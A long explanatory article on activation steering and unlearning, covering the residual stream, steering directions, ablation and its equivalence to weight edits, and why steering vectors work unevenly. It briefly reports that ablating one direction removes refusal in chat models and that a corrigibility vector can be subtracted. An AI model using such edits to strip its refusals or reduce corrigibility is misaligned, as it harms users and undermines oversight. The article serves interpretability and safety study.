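# Activation steering by suppressing residual-stream contributions: how it works and where it fails to remove information

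## What is the residual stream, and what would it mean to delete a fact?

Activation steering techniques change what a language model writes by altering the numbers it computes while it runs. The prompt stays the same, and in the basic version so do the trained weights. An engineer finds a vector that seems to represent a concept or behaviour, then adds it to the model's internal state, subtracts it, or projects it out. Researchers have used such edits to shift the sentiment of a text, make it less toxic, and switch refusals on and off. Some have also tried to use them to make models forget private personal details, copyrighted passages, or knowledge useful for building a weapon. Whether such an edit removes information or only keeps it out of the output depends on how a language model works and on what "removal" means.

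### Tokens, weights and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. There are often billions of them, and they stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and a prompt. A new prompt produces new activations from the same weights, so an edit to the activations lasts only as long as someone keeps applying it.

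Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block, made of several heads that move information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (or MLP), which transforms each position separately and often helps retrieve facts.

### The residual stream as a sum

At every token position, the model keeps one running vector, the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. The first attention block computes a vector from the streams at this position and the earlier ones, and adds it to the stream at this position. The first feed-forward block computes another vector from the updated stream and adds that to the stream. Every later layer repeats these two steps.

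Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers communicate through it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, unroll the steps into a single sum. In slightly simpler notation, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

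$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (a_k + m_k)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_k$ is the output of the attention block in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of its feed-forward block. The attention term splits further, since the heads of a block run in parallel and $a_k$ is the total of what they write. Each vector in the sum is a contribution.

The contributions add up, but they are not independent. The feed-forward block in layer 10 computes its output from the stream it receives, so changing what layer 3 writes also changes what layer 10 writes. The formula also leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block uses it. Barez and colleagues explain that, for a fixed input, this roughly multiplies every contribution by the same factor.

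A contribution stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. The stream may therefore have nothing left along some direction because a contribution and its opposite sum to zero, while the component that wrote the original contribution still has the weights that produced it.

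### From the residual stream to a word

After the last layer, the unembedding turns the stream into output. It is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and multiplying it by the stream gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If an edit subtracts 4 from the first token's logit, the probabilities become about 4%, 71% and 26%. The most likely token changes, although everything the model computed before the edit stays the same. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so repeated sampling can still produce the suppressed token.

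Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits in the example doesn't change the probabilities, so the stream can change in ways that don't affect the output.

### Concepts as directions

Steering assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which is that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. If this is true, the projection of the residual stream onto that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and moving the stream along the direction changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

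The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that all the features a network uses are directions, and a weak form, that some are. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) collects evidence against the strong form. For example, some language models represent the days of the week on a circle. In two models, researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often occur together in training text, but none between companies and their chief executives, which occur together less often. The weak form has a good deal of support. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) reports that, in each of 13 chat models, removing one direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests.

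A model may represent a behaviour in places other than a direction that controls it. Barez and colleagues argue that a model may encode refusal across many layers and components, so a successful steering direction does not rule out other structures that matter. Transformers may also represent more features than the residual stream has dimensions, an idea known as superposition. Feature directions could then be only nearly perpendicular, so editing along one would disturb others.

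Failing to find a direction is also weak evidence that the information is absent. Lee and colleagues' survey describes an experiment on a model trained on records of Othello games, which used probes, small predictors trained to read a piece of information from hidden activations. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were only 62–75% accurate. Accuracy rose to 99% when the probes were trained to distinguish the discs of the player to move from the opponent's. The activations did contain the board state, but encoded by player rather than by color. The survey also notes that papers often conflate whether a probe can read a feature from the activations with whether the model uses that feature to produce its output, which only an intervention can test.

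### Suppression, deletion and three claims about forgetting

Unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model lose chosen knowledge and keep the rest. The result can be either suppression or deletion. Suppression removes a representation from the output, or cancels its effect there, but leaves the information somewhere in the model. Deletion requires that the model hold no more of the target information than a model that never trained on it.

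*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, sorts methods by whether they are meant to remove information or suppress it. Suppression methods can act on the prompt, the hidden state or the logits, and steering at run time acts on the hidden state. The survey describes suppression as more pragmatic because true removal often requires modifying all the parameters, which scales badly and can make the model less useful.

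A method designed to delete a fact may not delete it, and "the model has forgotten this fact" can mean three different things.

The output claim is that the model does not state the fact. Evaluators test this by prompting the model, and their result covers only the prompts and sampling they tried.

The activation claim is that the activations do not carry the fact. Researchers usually test this with a probe, and the result holds only for the layers, token positions, prompts and kind of probe they used.

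The weight claim is that the model's weights do not hold the fact. Nobody can check this by looking the fact up. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that a model is not a database, and that there is no clean way to find and delete one item in its parameters. Evaluators have to test the claim indirectly, for example by training the model a little further and checking whether the knowledge returns faster than it would if the weights no longer held it.

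Information can be absent from a model's output but still present in its activations. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) derives this from softmax, whose output doesn't change when all logits rise by the same amount. If moving the final hidden state along some direction raises all logits equally, whatever the model encodes along that direction stays in the activations without affecting the output. The paper's theorem, which assumes well-behaved noise in the hidden state, gives separate bounds for how much information reaches the output and how much the hidden state carries. The first depends on the unembedding and the second on the layers before it, so the first can be zero while the second is arbitrarily large.

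Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, produced the same gap in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained 100 small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, to stop reporting one feature of the input. The silenced output then scored 0.505 at detecting the feature, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring one number, the output's bias, to its earlier value raised the score to 0.815. The compressing half of each network was frozen during the suppression, so the information was bound to survive there. The experiment shows that a silenced output may need only a small change to work again, but not how often unlearning in language models leaves information this easy to recover. Samanta et al. also warn that a probe's failure to find information does not prove the information is gone.

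The activation claim can also hold while the weight claim fails. If a program removes a direction from the stream on every run, the stream may no longer carry the concept along that direction, but the weights are unchanged and turning the program off undoes the removal. Conversely, a model whose weights never held a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it, which Bogen and colleagues discuss as "ununlearning".

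### The retrained reference model

Deletion needs a standard of comparison, and the usual one is a model trained without the data in question. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) states the aim formally. Let $\theta$ be the weights of a model trained on a dataset $D$, let $D_f$ be the forget set, the part whose knowledge should go, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the training procedure. Unlearning should then give

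$$\mathrm{Unlearn}(\theta, D_f) \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus D_f)$$

The right-hand side is the retrained reference model. Retraining takes so much compute that most methods instead minimise a substitute, $L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$. The first term penalises knowledge of the forget set, the second protects performance on the retain set, which is the data the model should still know, and $\lambda$ balances them. The substitute does not include the reference model, so a low value does not by itself mean that the unlearned model resembles it.

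Reference models are rare mainly because they are expensive. Retraining starts from scratch, and each new deletion request would require another run unless the developer handled requests in batches. It is also hard to decide what belongs in the forget set. Bogen and colleagues use the example of Spiderman: a developer could remove every copyrighted image of the character it finds and still leave in photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween. Even a perfect reference model, trained without a certain phone number, might generate that number from what it learned about phone numbers in general. This is why deletion is defined using "no more than" instead of zero.

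Retraining from a pretrained checkpoint sets a weaker standard for deletion than retraining from scratch. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied image classifiers built from a general pretrained model. They retrained that model without any pictures of birds, and its accuracy on birds was 0%. When they copied bird-related features from the original classifier into the retrained model's middle layers, accuracy rose to between 96% and nearly 100%. They concluded that features from pretraining had survived. The test makes recovery easy because it injects amplified values from a model that recognises birds, so it may partly measure how readily the later layers respond to those values. Still, a checkpoint whose pretraining covered the topic cannot stand in for a model never trained on it.

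### What the benchmarks measure

*TOFU* (2024) avoids the problem of pretraining by using biographies of 200 fictitious authors, written by GPT-4, with 20 question-and-answer pairs for each author. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs and then try to make it forget some of the authors. The standard forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10% contain 2, 10 and 20 authors, according to *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). Researchers also ask the model about real authors and world facts to check whether it has lost other knowledge.

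Building a reference model takes little compute here, because it only requires fine-tuning the same base model on the retain set. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) explains how the benchmark's "forget quality" score uses this model. For each question about a forgotten author, evaluators take the ratio between the likelihoods that a model gives to paraphrases of the right answer and to altered, wrong answers. They do this for the unlearned model and the reference model, then use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the two sets of ratios could come from one distribution. A high p-value means that the test found no clear difference between them. Even with a proper reference model, this score compares output probabilities, so it is evidence only about the output claim.

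*MUSE* (2024) uses real text. Its news part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, divided at random into forget, retain and holdout sets. In its books part, the forget set is the Harry Potter novels and the retain set is material from a Harry Potter fan wiki, so a method has to remove the books but keep general knowledge of their world. MUSE tests separately whether a model can reproduce passages word for word and whether it can answer questions about their content.

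WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing gives 25%, and papers commonly treat a score near that level as success. That threshold only roughly approximates a reference model's score. A model that had never read anything hazardous might still beat 25% by using general science knowledge, and a score well below 25% would suggest that the model can still tell which answer is right. As Reisizadeh and colleagues point out, a method can also ruin multiple-choice accuracy just by changing how the model ranks a few candidate tokens at one position, while free-form text decoded from the hidden states still contains the answer.

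A model that has lost all its abilities and answers at random would also score about 25% on WMDP. Studies that use WMDP therefore often also report MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge that *ICCU* (2026) and others use as their reference for general capability. Developers hope for a WMDP score near 25% and an MMLU score close to the original model's.

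## How does adding or subtracting a direction change the output?

To steer a model, an engineer chooses a direction, a layer and token positions at which to apply it, and a strength. These choices are most of the work, because the edit itself is one line of vector arithmetic.

### Finding a direction from contrasting prompts

The most common method is to run the model on two sets of prompts, one that shows a concept and one that doesn't, and compare the activations. Let $P$ be the first set, $N$ the second, and $h_i$ the residual stream for prompt $i$ at a chosen layer and token position. The difference in means is

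$$d = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} h_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} h_i$$

Whatever the two sets of prompts have in common on average cancels out in $d$, but all other average differences between them remain. If the polite prompts are mostly longer than the rude ones, a "politeness" direction will partly represent prompt length. Dividing $d$ by its norm gives a unit vector $v$.

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues used only one prompt in each set and called the method activation addition. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the result to the model's activations while it continued a new text. Adding this vector changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. They compared steering vectors to "virtual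 bias terms", because a bias is a constant that a layer adds to every input. In GPT-2-XL, adding a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy direction because the two prompts differ in many ways at once. Later in 2023, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. Both prompts in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question, but one ended with the letter of the answer that showed a behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at the answer letter and averaged the differences. Since the prompts in a pair differ by only one letter, nearly everything unrelated to the behaviour cancels. The effect of the letter itself also cancels if "A" is the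 answer that shows the behaviour about as often as "B".

They tested seven behaviours, including corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people change it. On corrigibility questions, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector worked less well. Subtracting it lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the probability slightly, to 0.60. Averages like these can also hide prompts on which a vector has no effect or the opposite of the intended one, a problem that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) investigates.

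Adding a difference in means moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes when this move is optimal, using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. If the two sets of activations form Gaussian clouds with the same shape and different centres, the optimal move is to shift every point by the difference between the centres. If the clouds have different shapes, or each consists of several clusters, a single shift is only an approximation.

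### Using a probe's weights instead

A linear probe gives each activation $h$ a score $w \cdot h$, and training adjusts $w$ until the score separates the two sets. The weights $w$ are also a vector in the residual stream's space, so an engineer can steer the model by adding or subtracting $w$.

The two methods often give nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average similarity across layers was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations were harder to separate.

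The directions can differ because a probe may use parts of the stream that the concept doesn't affect but that help cancel noise. Suppose the stream has two entries and the difference in means is $d = (1, 0)$, so the concept affects only the first entry. Within each set, both entries have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The Fisher discriminant, a standard formula for the best linear separator, is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1} d$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each set. Here it points along $(1, -0.8)$. The second entry tracks the noise in the first, so subtracting some of it makes the score more accurate. But steering along $(1, -0.8)$ would also lower the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect.

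Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a continuous family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} d$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives a direction suited to probing, and a very large one gives the difference in means. They compared all directions at the same side effect, which they defined as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated sentences. Without this control, a direction could seem to steer better simply by disturbing the model more.

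The best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, however, a direction partway along the family steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means itself, though this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matched texts for probing and steering. The results cover only directions computed from this formula, and a trained probe may behave somewhat differently. They still give a reason to doubt that removing the direction that best controls an output also removes the one that best reveals the information.

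### Addition, subtraction and directional ablation

Let $v$ be a unit vector and $a$ a positive number. The three basic edits are

$$\text{addition:} \quad h' = h + a v$$

$$\text{subtraction:} \quad h' = h - a v$$

$$\text{directional ablation:} \quad h' = h - (h \cdot v)\, v$$

The number $h \cdot v$ is the projection of the stream $h$ onto $v$. Adding the direction raises this number by $a$, subtracting it lowers the number by $a$, and ablating it sets the number to zero, whatever it was before. All three leave the part of $h$ perpendicular to $v$ unchanged.

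Subtracting $a v$ removes no information at the layer where it happens, because it shifts the streams for all prompts by the same vector. The differences between streams stay the same, and adding $a v$ back restores the originals. Subtraction changes the output by moving the stream to a region where later layers and the unembedding respond differently. Ablation does discard information, because two streams that differed only along $v$ become identical. However, it discards only one number at each position where it acts, and the concept may still be readable from the numbers that remain.

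Here is a small example with a three-entry stream and no normalisation. Three components write the contributions $(1, 0, 1)$, $(0, 2, 0)$ and $(3, 0, 0)$, so the stream is

$$h = (4, 2, 1)$$

Suppose the residual-stream vector is $h = (4, 2, 1)$ and the direction is $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is $4 \times 0.6 + 2 \times 0.8 = 4$. The vocabulary has two tokens, A and B, whose rows in the unembedding are $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$. A's logit is therefore 4 and B's is 2, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.88.

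Ablation subtracts $4v = (2.4, 3.2, 0)$ and leaves $(1.6, -1.2, 1)$. A's logit falls to 1.6 while B's stays at 2, so A's probability falls to 0.40.

| Edit | Stream afterwards | Projection onto $v$ | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 1) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Add $2v$ | (5.2, 3.6, 1) | 6 | 5.2 | 2 | 0.96 |
| Ablate $v$ | (1.6, −1.2, 1) | 0 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.40 |
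| Subtract $5v$ | (1, −2, 1) | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |

Subtracting $5v$ overshoots zero, leaving the stream at −1 along $v$, and makes A even less likely than ablation does. Subtracting $4v$ would have matched ablation exactly for this prompt, but on a prompt whose projection was 1, it would leave −3.

A's logit stays above zero after ablation because only part of A's row lies along $v$. The rest of the row, $(0.64, -0.48, 0)$, is perpendicular to $v$, and its dot product with the original stream gives the remaining 1.6.

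Ablation also gives the same result if it acts on each contribution separately. The three contributions have projections of 0.6, 1.6 and 1.8. Removing these leaves

$$(0.64, -0.48, 1) + (-0.96, 0.72, 0) + (1.92, -1.44, 0) = (1.6, -1.2, 1)$$

which is the same stream as before. The example treats the contributions as fixed, which they are not in a real model.

Normalisation would change the numbers but not the overall result. A common version divides the stream by the root mean square of its entries. Ablation shortens the stream in the example from about 4.6 to 2.2, so normalisation then multiplies what is left by a factor about twice as large as before. A's probability would fall from 0.68 to 0.42.

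### Why ablation at every layer is the same as a weight edit

Another way to carry out ablation is to change the weights so that no component writes along $v$. Arditi and colleagues describe this equivalence, which holds because projection is linear, so projecting each contribution separately and then adding the results is the same as projecting the sum.

Write the projection as a matrix, $\Pi = I - v v^\top$, so that ablation turns $h$ into $\Pi h$. Every attention or feed-forward block ends by multiplying some internal vector $z$ by an output matrix $W$ and adding a bias $b$, if it has one. Its contribution is $Wz + b$. Projecting the contribution gives

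$$\Pi (W z + b) = (\Pi W) z + \Pi b$$

so a block with output matrix $\Pi W$ and bias $\Pi b$ writes the projected contribution directly.

One model keeps its original weights, and a program ablates $v$ from the stream at the start and after every block. A second model runs without intervention but has edited weights, with $v$ projected out of every token embedding, every positional embedding if the model adds them to the stream, and every output matrix and bias.

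Both models start with the same stream, $\Pi h_0$. Suppose they still have the same stream $h$ when they reach some block. This stream has nothing along $v$, so $\Pi h = h$. The block reads the same input in both models and computes the same $z$. In the first model, the block adds its contribution and the program then projects the total:

$$\Pi (h + W z + b) = h + \Pi W z + \Pi b$$

In the second, the edited block adds $\Pi W z + \Pi b$ to $h$, which gives the same vector. The two streams therefore agree after this block. Repeating the argument shows that they agree after every block, so the final logits are the same.

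The argument still holds if each block normalises its input, because both models normalise the same stream. If a model also rescales the entries of a block's output, the projection has to come after that rescaling.

The equivalence holds only if the edit covers everything that writes to the stream. If a program ablates $v$ at a single layer, later blocks can write along $v$ again. Editing only some of the matrices has a similar problem. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), some edits change only six output matrices. The paper explains that such an edit is exact for what those matrices add, but other layers can still write to the same part of the stream.

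Building the ablation of $v$ into the weights makes it permanent, so it applies whenever anyone runs the edited model. The edited model computes exactly what the original computes under run-time ablation, so editing the weights removes no more information. If the residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, each edited matrix can still write to the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to $v$.

### Choosing the layer and token positions

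An edit may have less effect if it comes before the model has formed the concept or after the model has finished using it. Panickssery and colleagues saw signs of both in Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers. Activations began to group by behaviour about a third of the way through. The researchers added and subtracted each vector at every layer, and the effect was largest around layer 13. When they applied the layer 13 vector at other layers, its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. They suggested that by then the model had already used the relevant information for further processing.

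Many engineers therefore start by steering near the middle of a model, but steering there can fail to change factual answers. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer to show which token the model would output if it stopped there. In Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens never gave the right answer at layers 0 to 15 on five kinds of question, such as arithmetic and geography. A small neural network trained on the activations could recover most of the answers at layer 15, so the information was present, but not in a form that the unembedding could use. Steering at the middle layer did not change which city the model named, but the same method at layer 22 changed answers of "London" to "Paris".

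In Billa's approximation, adding $d$ to the residual stream changes the logits by roughly what the unembedding produces from $d$ alone. Steering should work if this gives the target token a high score, but the effect is unpredictable if it favours unrelated tokens. Across 24 groups of concepts in five models, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer predicted how well steering could work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. These tests used single-token answers. A behaviour such as corrigibility may depend on later layers turning the edited stream into something the unembedding can use, so a middle layer can still be the right place to steer it.

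Engineers also have to choose which token positions to edit. Turner and colleagues added their vector at selected positions in the prompt, and Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt. Attention carries information forward from earlier positions, so an edit at a prompt position can affect all the text that follows. Repeating the edit at every new token has a stronger effect, but Panickssery and colleagues noted that it limits how large each edit can be before the writing gets worse. They suggested that editing fewer positions might give a better trade-off.

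### Choosing the strength

Making a vector stronger doesn't simply produce more of the concept. Suppose an engineer adds $a v$ to the final stream, again without normalisation. Each token's logit changes by $a u_i$, where $u_i$ is the product of its unembedding row and $v$. Differentiating the softmax gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{da} = p_i \left( u_i - \sum_j p_j u_j \right)$$

As $a$ increases, a token becomes more likely as long as its $u_i$ is above the average $u_j$ over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. This average also rises, because probability moves towards tokens with high $u_i$. Once the average passes a token's own $u_i$, that token becomes less likely, and in the end only the tokens with the highest $u_i$ remain likely.

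Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved this pattern for a simplified language model steered with a difference in means. In that model, tokens related to the target concept reach their peak probability at higher strengths than unrelated tokens, which leaves a useful range before the output collapses into a few words. The overall probability of the concept follows an S-shaped curve. They also proved that, near zero, the average prediction error grows with the square of the strength, so even weak steering adds some error. Experiments on eleven language models mostly agreed, though at some strengths the output was mainly punctuation instead of words related to the concept.

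The result for very strong steering applies to full transformers. As $a$ grows, $a v$ becomes much larger than everything else in the stream, and normalisation removes differences in vector length. The model therefore ends up with the same next-token probabilities whatever the prompt was.

The same value of $a$ can have little effect at one layer and ruin the output at another, because the typical length of the residual-stream vector changes with depth and between models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the stream vector's average length at that layer. Raj first chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, then the strength that changed it most without reducing accuracy on any of three general benchmarks by more than a set limit. Raj checked this limit using the lower end of a confidence interval, which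 is stricter than using the average.

Raj then fixed these settings and tested them on new questions. With a budget of one percentage point, 37.5% of the settings that used any steering still changed the behaviour and stayed within budget, compared with 72.7% at three points and 76.8% at five. Random vectors of the same length and vectors made from shuffled labels changed behaviour much less, so the results depended on the direction, not just on disturbing the model. But some settings that passed the three benchmarks harmed abilities that the benchmarks didn't cover.

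A simpler search can work when there is less data. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) describes one that tests whole-number strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers, on five questions each. Among the settings that score at least 75 for coherence, it keeps the one where the trait is strongest, then repeats the search around that setting in steps of 0.1.

An engineer who fixes the strength before comparing layers can miss a good combination. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), a strength of 0.3 worked better than 0.1 or 0.2 at layers 11 to 13. From layer 16 onwards, 0.3 was often no better than 0.1, and from layer 19 it was sometimes worse.

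### A test of addition and ablation in a large model

The best-known result of this kind is Arditi and colleagues' finding about refusal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) studied a milder behaviour and compared ablation with a random direction.

The study gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 everyday requests, such as comforting a friend whose father had died. A panel of language models labeled 58 of the replies as answers and the other 42 as "derailed", meaning they asked for clarification, went off task, or otherwise did not comply, refuse or offer an alternative. Nearly all the derailed replies were clarifying questions.

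Jalal-Kamali first trained linear probes on the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. The best probe predicted whether the model would derail with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. Probes on a much smaller model that had only read the prompts reached 0.72, so some of the accuracy probably came from ambiguity in the prompts.

To test whether the model used this information, Jalal-Kamali split the prompts in half, computed a difference in means at layer 40 on one half, and tested it on the other. Adding the unit direction at that layer with strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12 gave derail rates of 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86%. The stream's median length at layer 40 was 12.1, so the largest edits were about as long as the stream, but the text stayed fluent.

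For the ablation test, Jalal-Kamali projected the same direction out at all 80 layers, so that later layers could not write it back. The number of test prompts on which the model derailed fell from 21 to 9 out of 50, and from 23 to 5 when the two halves swapped roles. When a random direction was ablated instead, the counts were 19 and 23. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 of 50 replies in one half and 44 of 50 in the other, but it had almost no effect on how often the model derailed. The directions from the two halves had a cosine similarity of 0.82, so they were unlikely to be accidents of a particular set of prompts.

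This is good evidence that the direction affects the behaviour, though it comes from one model, 100 prompts and a single random direction. Jalal-Kamali did not run a probe on the ablated activations, so the model may still have represented a prompt's ambiguity when it stopped asking questions about it.

Ablation left some derails, whereas subtracting 12 units at one layer removed them all. This is probably because ablation only sets the stream's component along the direction to zero, while a large subtraction pushes it past zero to the side associated with answering. The lower derail rate therefore doesn't mean that subtraction removed more of the representation.

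## Why does a steering vector work on some prompts and fail on others?

When an engineer uses a steering vector to suppress something, a good average effect can hide the prompts on which the model still produces it.

### The first large test of reliability

Early papers on steering mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt separately. Using Panickssery and colleagues' method, they built vectors from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a persona or a risky behaviour, and tested them on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question they computed

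$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-)$$

where $y_+$ is the answer that shows the behaviour and $y_-$ is the other answer. They applied each vector with seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to $m$. The slope of this line is the steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector favours the wrong answer, and they called such prompts anti-steerable.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In a dataset about corrigibility, most prompts clustered around a high value. In others, such as one about preferring immediate rewards, the prompts formed two groups, and sometimes one group had a negative slope. Nearly half of the prompts in several datasets were anti-steerable.

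Some of this variation came from the answer format. For some behaviours, steering worked better when the target answer was "A", and for others when it was "B", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training data. The usual corrections for letter bias don't help, because they adjust how likely the model is to choose a letter, not how much steering changes that likelihood. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

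Tan and colleagues also built vectors with one version of a prompt and tested them with another, in which the user's message began with an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer with the first version were usually easy to steer with the second, with rank correlations of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen. But steerability fell on average, especially in Qwen, and several vectors transferred poorly. Transfer tended to be worse when the unsteered model behaved differently under the two versions, although this relationship was weak. This is a problem because engineers often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

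Steerability had a rank correlation of 0.77 between the two models, so Tan and colleagues concluded that it depends mostly on the dataset. But two models are a small sample. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models and found that results differed greatly between models. One of the methods, DoLa, adjusts only the output probabilities, favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. On one measure of truthfulness, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B's score from 0.41 to 0.52, left Llama 3 8B's at 0.49, and lowered Qwen 2 72B's from 0.63 to 0.46. The other two methods edit the stream at one layer, one by adding a vector to it and the other by replacing it with a vector, and their results also varied widely between models.

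### What predicts whether a vector will work

In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for an explanation in the activations. Braun tested steering on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat, using 250 pairs of prompts to build each vector and 500 prompts to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the test prompts, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

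Two properties of the training activations predicted which datasets steering would work well on. One was directional agreement, the cosine similarity between each prompt pair's activation difference $\Delta_i$ and the steering vector $s$, which is the average of these differences. Datasets with high similarity showed larger effects and fewer anti-steerable prompts.

Disagreement also makes $s$ shorter, because differences that point different ways partly cancel. If $\theta_i$ is the angle between $\Delta_i$ and $s$, then

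$$\|s\| = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|\Delta_i\| \cos\theta_i$$

In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were on average about twice as long as $s$, which would mean an average cosine with $s$ of about 0.5 if they all had the same length. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, which would mean an average cosine below 0.25 under the same assumption.

The other predictor was how well the two sets of activations separate along $s$. Braun projected them onto the line through their means and divided the distance between the means by the typical spread around them. When this ratio is high, the sets barely overlap and a shift by $s$ carries most activations from one set's range into the other's, whereas when it is low, many activations are already in the other set's range before steering.

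The model may represent the behaviour even when the two sets of activations separate poorly along $s$. In one dataset that steered poorly, the sets did not overlap at all along a direction fitted to tell them apart. This is only weak evidence of a real difference, though, because a classifier with 4,096 dimensions can nearly always separate the 1,000 activations it was fitted to.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the comparison to 38 datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They computed each predictor on one half of a dataset and steerability on the other half. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

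$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

where the denominator is the total variance within the two sets of activations.

| Predictor | What it measures | Correlation with steerability in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Length of the steering vector relative to the spread within each set | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Directional agreement | Average cosine between single differences and the steering vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
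| Manifold capacity | How few random dimensions are enough to separate the sets | 0.47 to 0.76 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Number of dimensions over which the differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

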